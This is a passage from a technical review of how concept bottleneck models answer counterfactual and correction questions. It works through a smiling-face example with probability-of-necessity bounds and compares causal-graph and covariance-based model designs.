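Here *t* runs over the possible values of the label head's inputs, w′ ∩ T means the new values of the inputs that the question changes, and t \ W means the existing values of the rest. To use the formula, one estimates the concepts from the image, enters the new values, reruns the label head, and averages over any uncertainty about the concepts. If the encoder gives a probability of 0.9 that the person is a man, the probability of "attractive" without the smile is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

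This is an override, averaged over the encoder's uncertainty. If the label head passes the test, editing the score gives the same answer as changing the world, and the user can compute it without a structural causal model. Causal knowledge is needed beforehand to choose the label head's inputs.

The formula works only if the new combination of inputs occurs in the data. Unsmiling men make up 24 per cent of the example population, so the data determine the label head's output for them. If every man in the data smiled, equivalent models could give different outputs for an unsmiling man, which is the same problem that empty rows cause.

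The largest set of inputs permitted for a question consists of the changed concepts and all their non-descendants. To handle several questions, a designer uses the concepts that appear in all of their sets. Any subset is also permitted, so she can drop concepts she does not want. To ask about smiling, for example, she can keep gender, hair colour and age as inputs if smiling does not affect them. Adding a question can shrink the set but never enlarge it, and a smaller set usually lowers accuracy.

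### What the three-concept model can answer

The test can also identify which questions a given model answers. For the label head that receives gender, smile and cheekbones, there are seven ways to choose one or more concepts to change. The last column gives the result for the smiling man with high cheekbones when the chosen concepts switch to their opposite values.

| Concepts changed | Do all equivalent models agree? | Output for the smiling man |
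|---|---|---|
| gender | yes | attractive |
| cheekbones | yes | attractive |
| smile | no | depends on the model |
| gender and cheekbones | yes | attractive |
| gender and smile | no | depends on the model |
| smile and cheekbones | yes | not attractive |
| all three | yes | not attractive |

The two open questions change the smile and let the cheekbones change in response. The paper's text lists gender with smile among the answerable questions and omits smile with cheekbones, but the result shown here follows from the criterion that Hwang and colleagues prove.

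The smile and cheekbones example also shows how the first view fits into this framework. A user can ask what the model would have output if the man had not smiled but his cheekbones had stayed high. Every equivalent model then outputs "attractive", the same result as the override. An override can therefore be read as a question about the world, but one that fixes every input to the label head, not just the concept the user mentions. Someone who asks only about the smile probably doesn't mean to keep the man's cheekbones high.

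### How far the data narrow the answer

Under the definition of consistency, a question counts as open whether equivalent models differ slightly or completely. In the face example, the data rule out half of the range from 0 to 1.

Let *a* be the share of people whose cheekbones are always high. With a smile, 60 per cent of people have high cheekbones, so the share whose cheekbones are raised by smiling is 0.6 − *a*. Without a smile, 30 per cent do, so the share whose cheekbones are lowered by smiling is 0.3 − *a*. The remaining share, 0.1 + *a*, always has low cheekbones. No share can be negative, so *a* lies between 0 and 0.3. The man's cheekbones are either always high or raised by smiling, so the probability that they would have stayed high without the smile is *a*/0.6, which lies between 0 and 0.5.

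The override's answer, "still attractive" with certainty, is outside this range. Whichever account of cheekbones is right, the output was at least as likely to change as to stay the same. The two views therefore give incompatible answers for this man, even though the answer about the world is a range.

The same calculation appears in epidemiology and law. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) study the "probability of necessity", the probability that an effect would have been absent without its cause, given that both occurred. If cause and effect share no hidden cause, this probability is at least 1 − 1/RR, where the relative risk RR is how many times more common the effect is with the cause than without it. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible for a harm, because the bound then guarantees that the cause was more likely than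 not necessary. For smiling and high cheekbones, the relative risk is 2. Tian and Pearl's bounds therefore put the probability that the smile was necessary between 0.5 and 1, which matches the range of 0 to 0.5 for "still attractive".

The range depends on two assumptions. One is that smile and cheekbones share no hidden cause. Tian and Pearl show that if a hidden cause, such as age, affected both, observational data alone would allow any probability from 0 to 1.

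An experiment could then narrow the range. Suppose researchers asked a random sample of people to keep a straight face and found high cheekbones in 40 per cent of them, compared with 30 per cent of people who happen not to smile. Combined with the original data, this result would imply a probability between 0.11 and 0.78 that a smiling person's high cheekbones would have stayed high without the smile.

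The other assumption is that the image reveals nothing relevant beyond the three concepts. A real photograph might show the man's bone structure and so indicate which group he belongs to. The probability for his image could then be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the average over smiling people with high cheekbones would have to stay below 0.5. The proof by Hwang and colleagues allows for such images, but their numerical example leaves them out.

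### Assuming that smiling never lowers cheekbones

In the first model, smiling lowers the cheekbones of 12 per cent of people, which is hard to believe. If we assume it lowers nobody's, the share 0.3 − *a* must be zero, so *a* is 0.3 and the probability of "still attractive" is exactly 0.5, as in the second model. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity and prove that it fixes the probability of necessity whenever cause and effect share no hidden cause. If they do share one, monotonicity helps only when experimental results are also available. With the imaginary experiment above, it would give 0.78.

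A designer who accepts monotonicity can keep all three concepts and still answer the question about the smile. The assumption cannot be confirmed from the existing data, because the first model violates it and fits the data equally well. Photographs of the same people with and without a smile, taken a few seconds apart, might help. If A and B are stable traits, 50 per cent of those with high cheekbones in the smiling photograph should also have them in the unsmiling one under the second model, and 30 per cent under the first.

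The result also relies on the concepts having only two values. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) studies outcomes with more than two ordered levels, where monotonicity narrows the range of possible probabilities but does not always reduce it to one number. Suppose that 20 per cent of smiling people have low cheekbones, 20 per cent medium and 60 per cent high, and that without a smile the shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent. Even if smiling never lowers anyone's cheekbones, the probability that a smiling man with medium cheekbones would still have medium cheekbones without the smile could be anything from 0 to 1.

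There is also a case for 0.3. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, consider models in which some randomness remains even after every cause is taken into account. In such a model, if there are no hidden factors, what would have happened without the smile is a fresh chance event. The man's high cheekbones while smiling then provide no evidence about it, so the answer is the ordinary rate among unsmiling people, 0.3. The first model gives the same number, but the nondeterministic model doesn't require a group of people whose cheekbones drop when they smile.

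Watson and Beckers also propose a weaker form of monotonicity, in which smiling never lowers a person's *chance* of high cheekbones, whatever their hidden factors. Their formula then allows any probability from about 0.21 to 0.5, so it cannot distinguish between the two models.

These numbers depend on a disputed assumption about whether each person really has a fixed response to both smiling and not smiling. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, traces the dispute to Judea Pearl, whose framework Hwang and colleagues use, and the statistician Philip Dawid. Pearl assumes that such responses always correspond to something real, so a counterfactual has a definite probability even if it cannot be determined from data. Dawid thinks that in many cases nothing real corresponds to them, and that counterfactuals are then meaningless. Beckers agrees with Dawid about the responses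 but argues that counterfactuals can still have probabilities, calculated with fresh chance events as above.

For cheekbones, Pearl's assumption looks reasonable. A person's bone structure stays the same from one moment to the next, and high cheekbones in a smiling photograph are some evidence about it. Beckers restricts his proposal to models that leave out no causes, which he says can be established for computer programs and manufacturing processes, for example. A model of the face with only gender, smile and cheekbones leaves out bone structure, so 0.3 is harder to defend than 0.5.

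### Explaining a model by replacing it

Suppose a company already uses the three-concept predictor, and a user asks what it would have output for the man without his smile. Removing cheekbones from the label head gives a definite answer, because the new predictor ignores the part of the face that nobody was sure about, but the user asked about the original predictor. In the example population, no label head that uses only smile and gender can match the original on more than 88 per cent of people. The best one outputs "not attractive" for everyone who is not smiling, which differs from the original for the 12 per cent who have high cheekbones and no smile.

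This objection matters less before a model is in use. Hwang and colleagues present their test as a way to design predictors, and a designer who knows in advance which questions users will ask can choose inputs to suit them. The objection matters more when the goal is to explain or audit a predictor that has already made decisions about people. In that case, keeping the original predictor and reporting the range of 0 to 0.5, with the assumptions behind it, would be more informative.

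Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, take roughly this approach to black boxes. They leave the classifier unchanged and add two components, a causal model of the concepts and a mapping from the concepts and other sources of variation to images. With these, they can change a concept, work out its effects on the other concepts, generate the corresponding image and run the classifier on it. They demonstrate the method on classifiers trained on CelebA.

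The method of Bjøru and colleagues gives a single probability if the causal model is fully specified. If the model is only partly specified, the method gives an interval that covers the causal models they have not ruled out. This is consistent with the impossibility result for black boxes because the added components supply information that the data lack. The explanation therefore depends on the quality of those components, and a poor image generator could mislead users about the classifier, even though it was meant to leave the classifier unchanged.

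Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, also keep the original predictor but assume that the analyst can only submit inputs and see outputs. They learn a causal graph that links nameable features to the predictions and allows for hidden common causes. The graph can separate features that influence the predictions from features that merely correlate with them. That would help an auditor who wants to know whether a predictor relies on smiles at all, though it is less specific than a probability for one man's photograph.

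### What a designer has to know

The closed-form formula uses the true concepts, but a working model has only estimates of them. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in these estimates carry over into the counterfactual answer, and leave reliable concept estimation from limited data to future work.

For CBMs, the problem goes beyond random error, because the encoder computes every concept score from the image. Smiling can therefore affect the gender score even though it does not affect the person's gender. Women in the example population smile more often than men, so an encoder might partly rely on the smile when it estimates gender. If so, the photograph would have produced a different gender score without the smile. A label head that uses smile and gender passes the test according to the causal graph, but the gender score it receives would be a descendant of the smile. Overriding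 the smile score would not reveal this, because it leaves the gender score unchanged. Leakage can therefore break the guarantee even when the designer's causal graph is correct.

The designer also has to know which concepts are descendants of the ones she wants to ask about. Hwang and colleagues point out that this takes much less knowledge than the full causal graph that many causal methods require. In their experiments on faces, they assumed from common sense that smiling affects the cheekbones and whether the mouth is open. But a smile also narrows the eyes and creases the skin around them, and the creases might change how old a person looks. If annotators judged age from the photographs, a concept such as "young" could be a descendant of smiling even though the person's real age is not.

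Mistakenly leaving out a concept that smiling does not affect may reduce accuracy, which the designer can measure on test data. But mistakenly keeping one that smiling does affect can make the answers wrong without a visible sign, because the formula still returns a number. Hwang and colleagues note that nobody can check such answers on real photographs, since the true process that generates faces is unknown.

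## Third view: the model should contain the causal relations between concepts

A designer who follows Hwang and colleagues has to remove the cheekbone concept from the label head to answer questions about the smile. On the third view, she should keep it and, if smiling raises the cheekbones, include that link in the predictor. When a user switches off the smile, the predictor should recompute the cheekbone value and use it to compute the label.

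One argument for building in such links is that explanations without them can mislead. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a CBM that diagnoses lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough". A user might conclude that suppressing the cough would lower the risk of cancer. Another argument is that when an expert corrects one concept, a model with links can also fix related concepts, whereas an ordinary CBM leaves those mistakes in place.

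Three recent designs build the causal relations between concepts into the model. De Felice and colleagues propose C²BM. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Causal CGM, and *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2026) introduces the newest of the three, the CNPC.

### Where the graph comes from

A Causal CGM can learn its graph during training. It keeps a weight for every ordered pair of variables, counting the label as a variable. The starting weights come from conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain one variable remains once another is known. Training then adjusts the weights, drops those below a threshold and penalises loops. In a second version, Dominici and colleagues first use a causal discovery algorithm to infer the causal graph from statistical patterns in the concept labels, then hold that graph fixed.

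C²BM combines data with background knowledge. Its discovery algorithm leaves a link without a direction when the data fit both directions equally well. For each such link, C²BM gives a language model passages retrieved from web pages and papers and asks it to choose either direction or no link. It repeats the query ten times and uses the most frequent answer.

De Felice and colleagues tested the method on simulated data from networks whose true links are known. On Asia, a lung-disease network with 8 links, the language model reduced the number of mistaken links from 3 to 1. On Sachs, a protein-signalling network with 17 links, it reduced them from 17 to 7. On Hailfinder, a weather network with 66 links, the number stayed at 22. The Sachs result is weaker evidence for the method because the documents supplied for that network appear to include the paper it comes from. Better language models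 help. In a separate comparison on Sachs, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the average number of mistakes from 8.5 to 3.

Chen and Zhao assume that the designer already has the graph and that no hidden factor affects two of its variables. For CelebA, they drew the graph by hand with five attributes, including smiling, high cheekbones and attractiveness.

### How each concept gets its value

In a Causal CGM, an encoder turns the image into two vectors per concept, one for the concept's presence and one for its absence. Concepts without parents in the graph get their values directly from the image. For any other concept, the model uses each parent's presence vector if the parent is present, its absence vector if it is absent, and a mixture of the two if the parent's value is uncertain. It weights these vectors by the strength of the links, and a small network turns them into a probability. The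 model repeats this down the graph until it reaches the label.

C²BM uses a simpler rule. It computes a weighted sum of each concept's parents, and a further function converts that sum into a probability. The sum is easy to interpret for any one input, but the weights can differ between inputs because a second network sets them for each one.

De Felice and colleagues give an example from the Asia network in which a correctly placed causal link has an implausible effect. Their model predicts with near certainty that a patient has lung cancer. In the network, "tuberculosis or lung cancer" is a cause of shortness of breath, and the model includes that link. But for this patient the link has a strong negative weight, which outweighs a positive one from bronchitis, so the model predicts no shortness of breath. A doctor would expect the link's weight to be positive.

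In the CNPC, an ordinary neural network estimates each attribute from the image. A separate probabilistic circuit, a large formula made of sums and products, holds the causal graph and the probabilities estimated from the labels. When nothing is changed, the CNPC predicts a label by taking every combination of attributes, multiplying the network's probability for that combination by the circuit's probability of the label given the combination, and adding up the results.

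### What happens when someone changes a concept

All three designs treat the change as an intervention, so it affects only the concept's descendants.

Dominici and colleagues illustrate this with a smiling CelebA face that their model labels as not attractive, not wearing lipstick and not wearing heavy makeup. Switching on "wearing lipstick" also switches on "attractive" and "heavy makeup" but leaves "smiling" unchanged. In reality, putting on lipstick does not apply the rest of the makeup, but they state that their graph describes how the model reasons, not how the world works. They point out that a model might well infer smoking from lung cancer, even though smoking causes the cancer.

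A graph also lets a user block a concept's effect on the label by fixing all of that concept's children. On CelebA, blocking reduced the effect to zero in the Causal CGM, while 98 per cent of it remained in a standard CBM, where every concept feeds the label directly. De Felice and colleagues also tested blocking on an invented hiring task in which a biased manager counts attractive people as "qualified". Fixing "qualified" removed the whole effect of "attractive" on "should be hired".

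These zeros follow from how the model's concepts are connected, and they apply only to the named concept. C²BM computes its weights for "should be hired" from the photograph, which still shows how attractive the person is. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) object that both C²BM and the Causal CGM use such extra information from the input without accounting for how much it contributes to the prediction.

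In the CNPC, a change produces two estimates of the other attributes. The neural network's estimate ignores the change, apart from the new value itself. The circuit's estimate follows the change through the graph but ignores the image. The CNPC combines them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

new probability ∝ (network's probability)^(1−α) × (circuit's probability)^α

Suppose the network gives the smiling man a probability of 0.95 for high cheekbones, and the circuit gives 0.3, the rate when nobody smiles. The blend is 0.86 with α = 0.3 and 0.39 with α = 0.9. The probability of "still attractive" is the same as the blend in each case.

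Blending the two estimates makes sense for a correction. If the network wrongly detected a smile, the photograph shows the man's cheekbones without one, and both estimates are evidence about them. Blending makes less sense for a counterfactual question about a man who really is smiling, because the photograph shows his cheekbones with the smile. Chen and Zhao use the method for corrections and leave counterfactual questions to future work. Even for corrections, they call the blend an approximation. An exact answer would require knowing how the image depends on the attributes after an intervention.

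### Accuracy and the effect of corrections

Adding links between concepts reduces accuracy little, if at all. On CelebA, averaged over all concepts and the label, the Causal CGM reached 78.2 per cent with a learned graph and 78.4 with a discovered one, against 79.0 for a CBM and 79.6 for a black box. On CIFAR-10 it reached 93.3 per cent, against 92.2 for the CBM. When De Felice and colleagues used CelebA to predict whether a person's mouth is slightly open, C²BM reached 74.7 per cent and a CBM 71.1. When they removed most of the concepts from Asia, C²BM stayed at 70.8 per cent while a CBM with a linear head dropped to 56.0. That advantage comes from the extra information C²BM takes from the input, so it isn't evidence for the graph.

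Kalampalikis and colleagues got less favourable results in an independent comparison, which tested both designs on pictures of clothing with an incomplete list of concepts. The Causal CGM reached 90.7 per cent when it was given a graph, but when it had to learn the graph itself it averaged only 68.8 per cent and results varied widely between runs. It also took eight to nine times as long to train as a CBM on this task, and was too slow to run on the bird data. C²BM reached 92.0 per cent on the clothing but scored three points lower than the CBM at predicting smiles on CelebA.

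Causal links should help most when someone corrects a model's concepts. Dominici and colleagues degraded CelebA inputs so that the models made more mistakes, then corrected concepts one by one. After seven corrections, the Causal CGM's accuracy on the uncorrected variables had risen by about 15 percentage points. A CBM needed all its concepts corrected for a similar gain. Kalampalikis and colleagues, who used a different set of CelebA attributes, found that C²BM barely improved until they had corrected more than five of its seven concepts.

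The CNPC performed about as well as its competitors on ordinary test images but much better on images unlike the training data. Chen and Zhao turned pictures of digit pairs upside down, which cut the accuracy of the attribute predictions from over 92 per cent to below 20. After one correction, the CNPC beat the next best model by 23 per cent at predicting the sum of the two digits. This is easier than it sounds because in 80 per cent of the pairs the second digit is one more than the first (with 0 following 9), so a circuit that receives the true first digit can usually predict the second without the picture. Accuracy on the upside-down images rose steadily with α, which means the model did best when it did not use the image at all.

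Like the earlier experiments on overrides, these experiments all test corrections. They show that the links contain useful information about which concepts occur together, but they do not test answers to "what if" questions.

Causal links between concepts can also help to explain a predictor that doesn't contain such links. *DiConStruct* (2024) trains a second model to imitate a black box, with a causal graph that connects the concepts to the black box's scores. On one image dataset and one tabular dataset, it imitated the black box more closely than other concept-based explainers did. The method leaves the black box unchanged, so the black box keeps its accuracy. Dominici and colleagues object that two models can make the same predictions in different ways, so the graph may describe only the second model. De Felice and colleagues add that the graph comes from observational data alone, which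 often fit several graphs.

### One graph and two answers for the same man

The main objection to the third view is that even a correct graph does not determine what would have happened to a particular person. The two models that gave probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 for the smiling man have the same graph. A designer could build the right link into her predictor, fit it perfectly, and still not know which probability is correct.

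The graph and the data together do determine an average. Smiling and cheekbones share no hidden cause in this example, so if nobody smiled, 30 per cent of people would have high cheekbones, the same share as among people who already do not smile. This also holds for smiling men as a group. The two models differ only in which smiling men make up the 30 per cent. In the model that gives 0.3, a smiling man's chance of having high cheekbones if he did not smile does not depend on whether he has them now. In the model that gives 0.5, half of the smiling men with high cheekbones would keep them and none of the others would gain them. Since 60 per cent of smiling men have high cheekbones, the average is again 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

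The average therefore leaves out the fact that this man's cheekbones are high when he smiles, and the graph does not determine how much that fact should count.

A defender can reply that people often need the average. Suppose an auditor asks what share of the smiling men, all of whom the model now labels "attractive", would keep that label if they stopped smiling. Overriding the smile score gives 60 per cent, because it leaves everyone's cheekbones as they are. The correct figure is 30 per cent, and every model that has the right graph and fits the data will produce it. The auditor gets this answer without removing the cheekbones from the label head. An answer about one man requires a further assumption, such as that smiling never lowers anybody's cheekbones.

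Dominici and colleagues can reply differently, because their question is about the model's reasoning. A trained Causal CGM determines one answer to that question, whichever account of real cheekbones is right. This argument extends the defence of overrides from a single label head to a chain of concepts. It has the same limit, since the answer may not hold for another network trained on the same photographs.

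### Inferring what is particular to the case

The first of the three steps for answering a counterfactual is to infer the unobserved factors from what happened. Dominici and colleagues do this with an encoder that computes vectors for each concept from the image. When the user changes a concept, the model recomputes that concept's descendants with the same vectors. However, nothing in the data shows whether the vectors represent the right factors.

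During training, the model predicts each concept from the true values of its parents, so it never has to predict the cheekbones of a smiling face with the smile switched off. Suppose the vectors record both the smile and the cheekbones visible in the photograph. One network could copy the recorded cheekbones. Another could copy them when the smile concept matches the recorded smile and output "low" when it doesn't. Both fit every training example, but if a user switches off the smile, the first leaves the man's cheekbones high and the second lowers them.

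An experiment by Dominici and colleagues suggests that this freedom matters in practice. They use an optional training term that rewards the model when changing one concept has a large effect on others. On images of simple shapes, with the same data and graph, adding this term raised the average effect in the model from 5.7 to 12.9 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed (99.5 per cent without the term and 99.4 with it).

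C²BM also adapts to each input, since its weights come from the image, but De Felice and colleagues make the more modest claim that their approximation and the graph are enough to compute the effects of interventions. They do not claim to recover the true equations, and they leave counterfactual questions for later work. The CNPC's circuit does not infer unobserved factors and computes the same average for every image.

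Biologists face a version of this problem when they ask how one particular cell would have looked after a treatment it never received. Andersson, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing*, built a model, scCBGM, around that question. The input is a list of how active each gene is in the cell, and the concepts include cell type, drug dose and treatment. The model works as follows:

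1. **Abduction:** an encoder splits the measurements into concept scores and a vector *u*, which stands for everything else about this cell.
2. **Action:** the user changes the treatment concept. The other concepts and *u* stay the same.
3. **Prediction:** a decoder turns the edited concepts and the old *u* back into gene activity.

The target is the outcome under the new concepts, averaged over all values of *u* compatible with the observed cell. Training penalises correlation between *u* and the concept scores to stop *u* from carrying information about the treatment. Andersson and colleagues also feed the concepts into every layer of the decoder, which makes edits more reliable when the concept labels are noisy. They test the edits on simulated cells whose true counterfactuals are known.

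The method assumes that the unobserved factors are independent of the concepts. This would be false if doctors gave a drug mainly to patients whose cells were already unusual. Independence is also not sufficient by itself, since the unobserved factors are independent of the smile in both models of the smiling man, and the two models still give different answers. A cell does provide more information than a yes-or-no cheekbone label, because thousands of gene measurements can reveal a lot about how it differs from other cells.

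Unlike the three predictors with graphs, scCBGM does not carry a change in one concept over to other concepts. If a drug switches on a pathway that is also on the concept list, the user has to edit both the drug and the pathway.

| Model | Does a change reach other concepts? | What it infers about this case | What it computes after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal CGM | yes | vectors for each concept | an answer for this image, which the data do not fix |
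| C²BM | yes | weights for each link | the effect of an intervention, adjusted to this image |
| CNPC | yes | attribute probabilities, but no unobserved factors | a population average blended with the image-based estimate |
| scCBGM | no | a vector for everything outside the concepts | the expected measurements of this cell |

### When the graph is wrong

So far the graph has been correct. If it is wrong, even the average can be wrong, and the error may not be detectable from the data. In the face example, gender and cheekbones are unrelated both among people who smile and among people who don't. Several graphs reproduce this pattern and match the table of faces exactly. The table below compares three of them.

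| Graph | High cheekbones if nobody smiled | Women if nobody smiled | Chance that the smiling man keeps his high cheekbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile affects cheekbones; a hidden factor links smile and gender | 30% | 52% | between 0 and 0.5 |
| Cheekbones affect smile; smile affects gender | 48% | 40% | 1 |
| A hidden factor links smile and cheekbones; smile affects gender | 48% | 40% | 1 |

Under either wrong graph, switching off the smile leaves the man's cheekbones high, just as an override does. No number of additional labelled photographs would expose the mistake. But both wrong graphs also imply that preventing people from smiling would turn some women into men. Rejecting that implication rules out both graphs and leaves the arrow from smile to cheekbones, assuming that no two effects happen to cancel exactly. This is a good argument for adding background knowledge to the data, as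 De Felice and colleagues do.

Graphs learned without such knowledge are sometimes wrong. In the simple shapes data, Dominici and colleagues made an object's size depend on its shape and horizontal position. The discovery algorithm recovered this rule, but the graph learned during training had an arrow from size to shape, so changing the shape would not change the size. Accuracy was about 99.4 per cent with both graphs.

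On CelebA, their two graphs differ on the relation in the face example. In the discovered graph, smiling raises the cheekbones, while in the learned graph neither affects the other and both affect heavy makeup. Switching off the smile would therefore change the cheekbones only in the first model, although the two models' accuracies differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Kalampalikis and colleagues use a third arrangement, in which high cheekbones help to predict smiling. They say they use causality only as a guiding analogy, so their arrows show the order of inference.

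De Felice and colleagues tested C²BM with wrong graphs by reversing, adding or removing a growing share of the links and retraining the model each time. With 5 per cent of the links altered, it predicted the label correctly in 71.8 per cent of cases on Asia and 74.0 per cent on Hailfinder. With all of them altered, it still reached 70.2 and 72.4 per cent. They also proved that C²BM can approximate any relation between input and label, whatever the graph, because it can adjust its weights to each input.

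They present this as robustness, and it is for someone who only wants the label. But the test did not measure how the altered links changed the model's answers to "what if" questions, which depend directly on the graph. Good test accuracy does not show that those answers are right, since C²BM predicts almost as well with a scrambled graph.

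## Fourth view: a changed concept is new evidence about the other concepts

In the three designs with causal graphs, changing a concept can alter its effects but not its causes. This makes sense if the user wants to know what a change would do, but people who change a concept in a working system are usually correcting the model's mistake about the input. On the fourth view, the model should treat such a correction as evidence about all the other concepts, including the causes of the one that changed.

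Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue for this view with a photograph of a yellow warbler. The model fails to identify the bird as mainly yellow, and a user corrects this. An ordinary CBM leaves the score for "yellow crown" unchanged, even though a mainly yellow bird is more likely than others to have a yellow crown. The user has to correct the crown separately, and then perhaps the breast and the belly. Adding a causal arrow between these concepts would be the wrong fix, since a yellow crown does not cause a yellow belly.

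### A joint distribution over concept scores

Vandenhirtz and colleagues' Stochastic CBM (SCBM) outputs a mean score for every concept and a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of scores varies together. These define a joint normal distribution over the scores. When a user supplies values for some concepts, the model updates the others with the standard conditioning formula:

new mean of R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S)

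Here S is the set of corrected concepts, R is the set of remaining concepts, μ denotes the original means, Σ the covariances, and η′_S the scores implied by the user's values. The bracketed term is how far the correction moved the scores in S, and the covariances convert that into a shift for each score in R. The model then samples yes-or-no values for the remaining concepts and averages the label head's outputs.

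The designer still has to choose the number η′ that represents "absent" or "present". Under the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues, if the model's score for a concept is already above the 95th percentile, entering "present" would lower it and push related concepts the wrong way. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead take the most extreme score in the right direction that stays within a 99 per cent confidence region around the model's estimate.

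Suppose the mean scores for one face are 1 for "smile" and 0.5 for "high cheekbones", with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6. A user reports that there is no smile. For a single concept, the confidence region extends 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, so the smile score drops to −1.58. The cheekbone score drops by 0.6 × 2.58, or about 1.55, to −1.05. The probability of high cheekbones therefore falls from 0.62 to 0.26.

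If the user had reported low cheekbones instead, the smile score would have dropped by the same 1.55. A covariance has no direction, so an SCBM that passes a change from the smile to the cheekbones must also pass changes from the cheekbones to the smile.

SCBMs predicted bird species slightly better than a plain CBM before any correction (69.9 against 67.7 per cent), and their accuracy rose faster as a simulated user corrected concepts. A 2022 design by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, which predicts concepts one after another, each from the image and the concepts before it, took 15 times as long as SCBMs to run on the test images.

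An SCBM has to be trained from scratch, even when a working CBM already exists. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead froze an existing CBM and trained only a small module that supplies the covariances. Training the module on the bird data took about 12 minutes, compared with more than two hours for a full SCBM. Averaged over the whole sequence of corrections, accuracy was 96.8 per cent, against 95.5 for the original CBM and 96.7 for the SCBM, though the SCBM was more accurate when only a few corrections had been made. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that this would help in medicine, where a regulator may already have approved the CBM.

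### Two other designs from 2024

Concept realignment doesn't use an explicit probability distribution. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network that takes the current concept scores, including any user corrections, and revises only the scores the user hasn't corrected. During training, a simulated user corrects one concept after another, starting with the one whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, and the network learns to bring the remaining scores closer to their true values.

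For birds, Singhi and colleagues sorted the 112 concepts into 28 groups and counted each corrected group as one correction. A plain CBM needed 13 corrections to go from about 68 to 90 per cent accuracy. Correcting all 28 groups gave 93.9 per cent. The model with realignment reached that level after about 16 corrections, and the plain CBM after about 24. On animal photographs, the model needed 12 corrections to reach 98 per cent with realignment and 19 without.

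The realignment network's answers also depend on how the simulated user behaved during training. When Singhi and colleagues corrected concepts in random order, a network trained on random corrections clearly outperformed one trained on corrections that started with the most uncertain concepts. Because the simulated user always entered true values, the network learned what "no smile" implies only from faces without a smile. If someone entered "no smile" for the smiling man, its output would be a guess that assumes the encoder had mistaken a straight face for a smile.

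Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, use an "energy", a number that is low when an image, a list of concepts and a label fit together well. It is a weighted sum of three networks' outputs, which score how well the image fits the label, the image fits the concepts, and the concepts fit the label. Once a user fixes some concepts, the probability of any completion is

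p(other concepts, label | image, fixed concepts) = e^(−energy) / Σ e^(−energy)

where the sum runs over all possible completions. The model was good at getting whole lists of concepts right. It predicted all 112 correctly for 71.3 per cent of bird photographs, against 36.4 per cent for a plain CBM.

But corrections improved the energy-based model's labels less than a plain CBM's. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the plain CBM's strict bottleneck. In their own model, the image also affects the label directly, so the concepts have less influence on it. A 2026 comparison, part of the work on latent classes described next, found the same weakness. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes and 892 concepts, the energy-based model's accuracy was 37.6 per cent before any corrections and averaged 33.3 per cent over a sequence of them, even though the corrections supplied true concept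 values.

### Typical combinations of concepts

The most effective of these methods at present dates from November 2026. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaces the normal distribution with a set of typical combinations of concepts, or latent classes, such as "black wings and a black body". For each image, the model outputs a weight for every class and, within each class, a separate probability for every concept. A correction changes only the weights:

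new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the reported values in that class

The probability of any other concept is its average over the classes, using the new weights.

Park's example is that people who wear earrings often wear a necklace too, because both go with dressing up. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs are dressed up, and each item has a probability of 0.8 for them and 0.2 for everyone else. The probability of a necklace starts at 0.5. When a user reports earrings, the probability that the person is dressed up rises to 0.8, and the probability of a necklace rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

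Park compared the methods on birds, correcting individual concepts in order of uncertainty. The plain CBM in this comparison passes yes-or-no concept values to its label head.

| Model | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after five corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Stochastic CBM | 69.9% | 87.5% |
| Latent Class CBM | 72.4% | 96.9% |

The bird data are unusually favourable to this approach. Concept labels are the same for a whole species, so a model that learns which concepts occur together is largely learning the list of species, and a few corrections can narrow that list to one. On CIFAR-10, where a vision-language model labelled each photograph separately, accuracy averaged over all corrections was 84.5 per cent for the Latent Class CBM, 83.0 for the SCBM and 81.9 for the plain CBM.

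On both CIFAR datasets, the SCBM's accuracy dropped after the first few corrections. Park attributes this to the SCBM pushing the corrected score to a fixed value and moving all the others along with it, sometimes in the wrong direction. The arithmetic for a single concept supports this explanation, since the score always moves by 2.58 standard deviations, even if the user only confirms a confident prediction. Such a confirmation hardly changes the weights in the Latent Class CBM. The Latent Class CBM also took only 1 to 3 milliseconds to correct ten concepts in 512 images, while the SCBM took about a second.

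Learning these dependencies takes data. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Park kept only 3 per cent of the concept labels, and the plain CBM overtook the Latent Class CBM after about 50 corrections.

When a model uses a correction to update other concepts, a user's mistake affects those concepts too. Park simulated a user who gives the wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. When the models treated every answer as correct, the Latent Class CBM averaged 82.3 per cent on birds, slightly below the plain CBM's 83.0. Building the error rate into the update raised its average to 93.7 per cent, while no other model exceeded 84.0. The adjusted model compares each answer with the others and gives little weight to one that doesn't fit them well.

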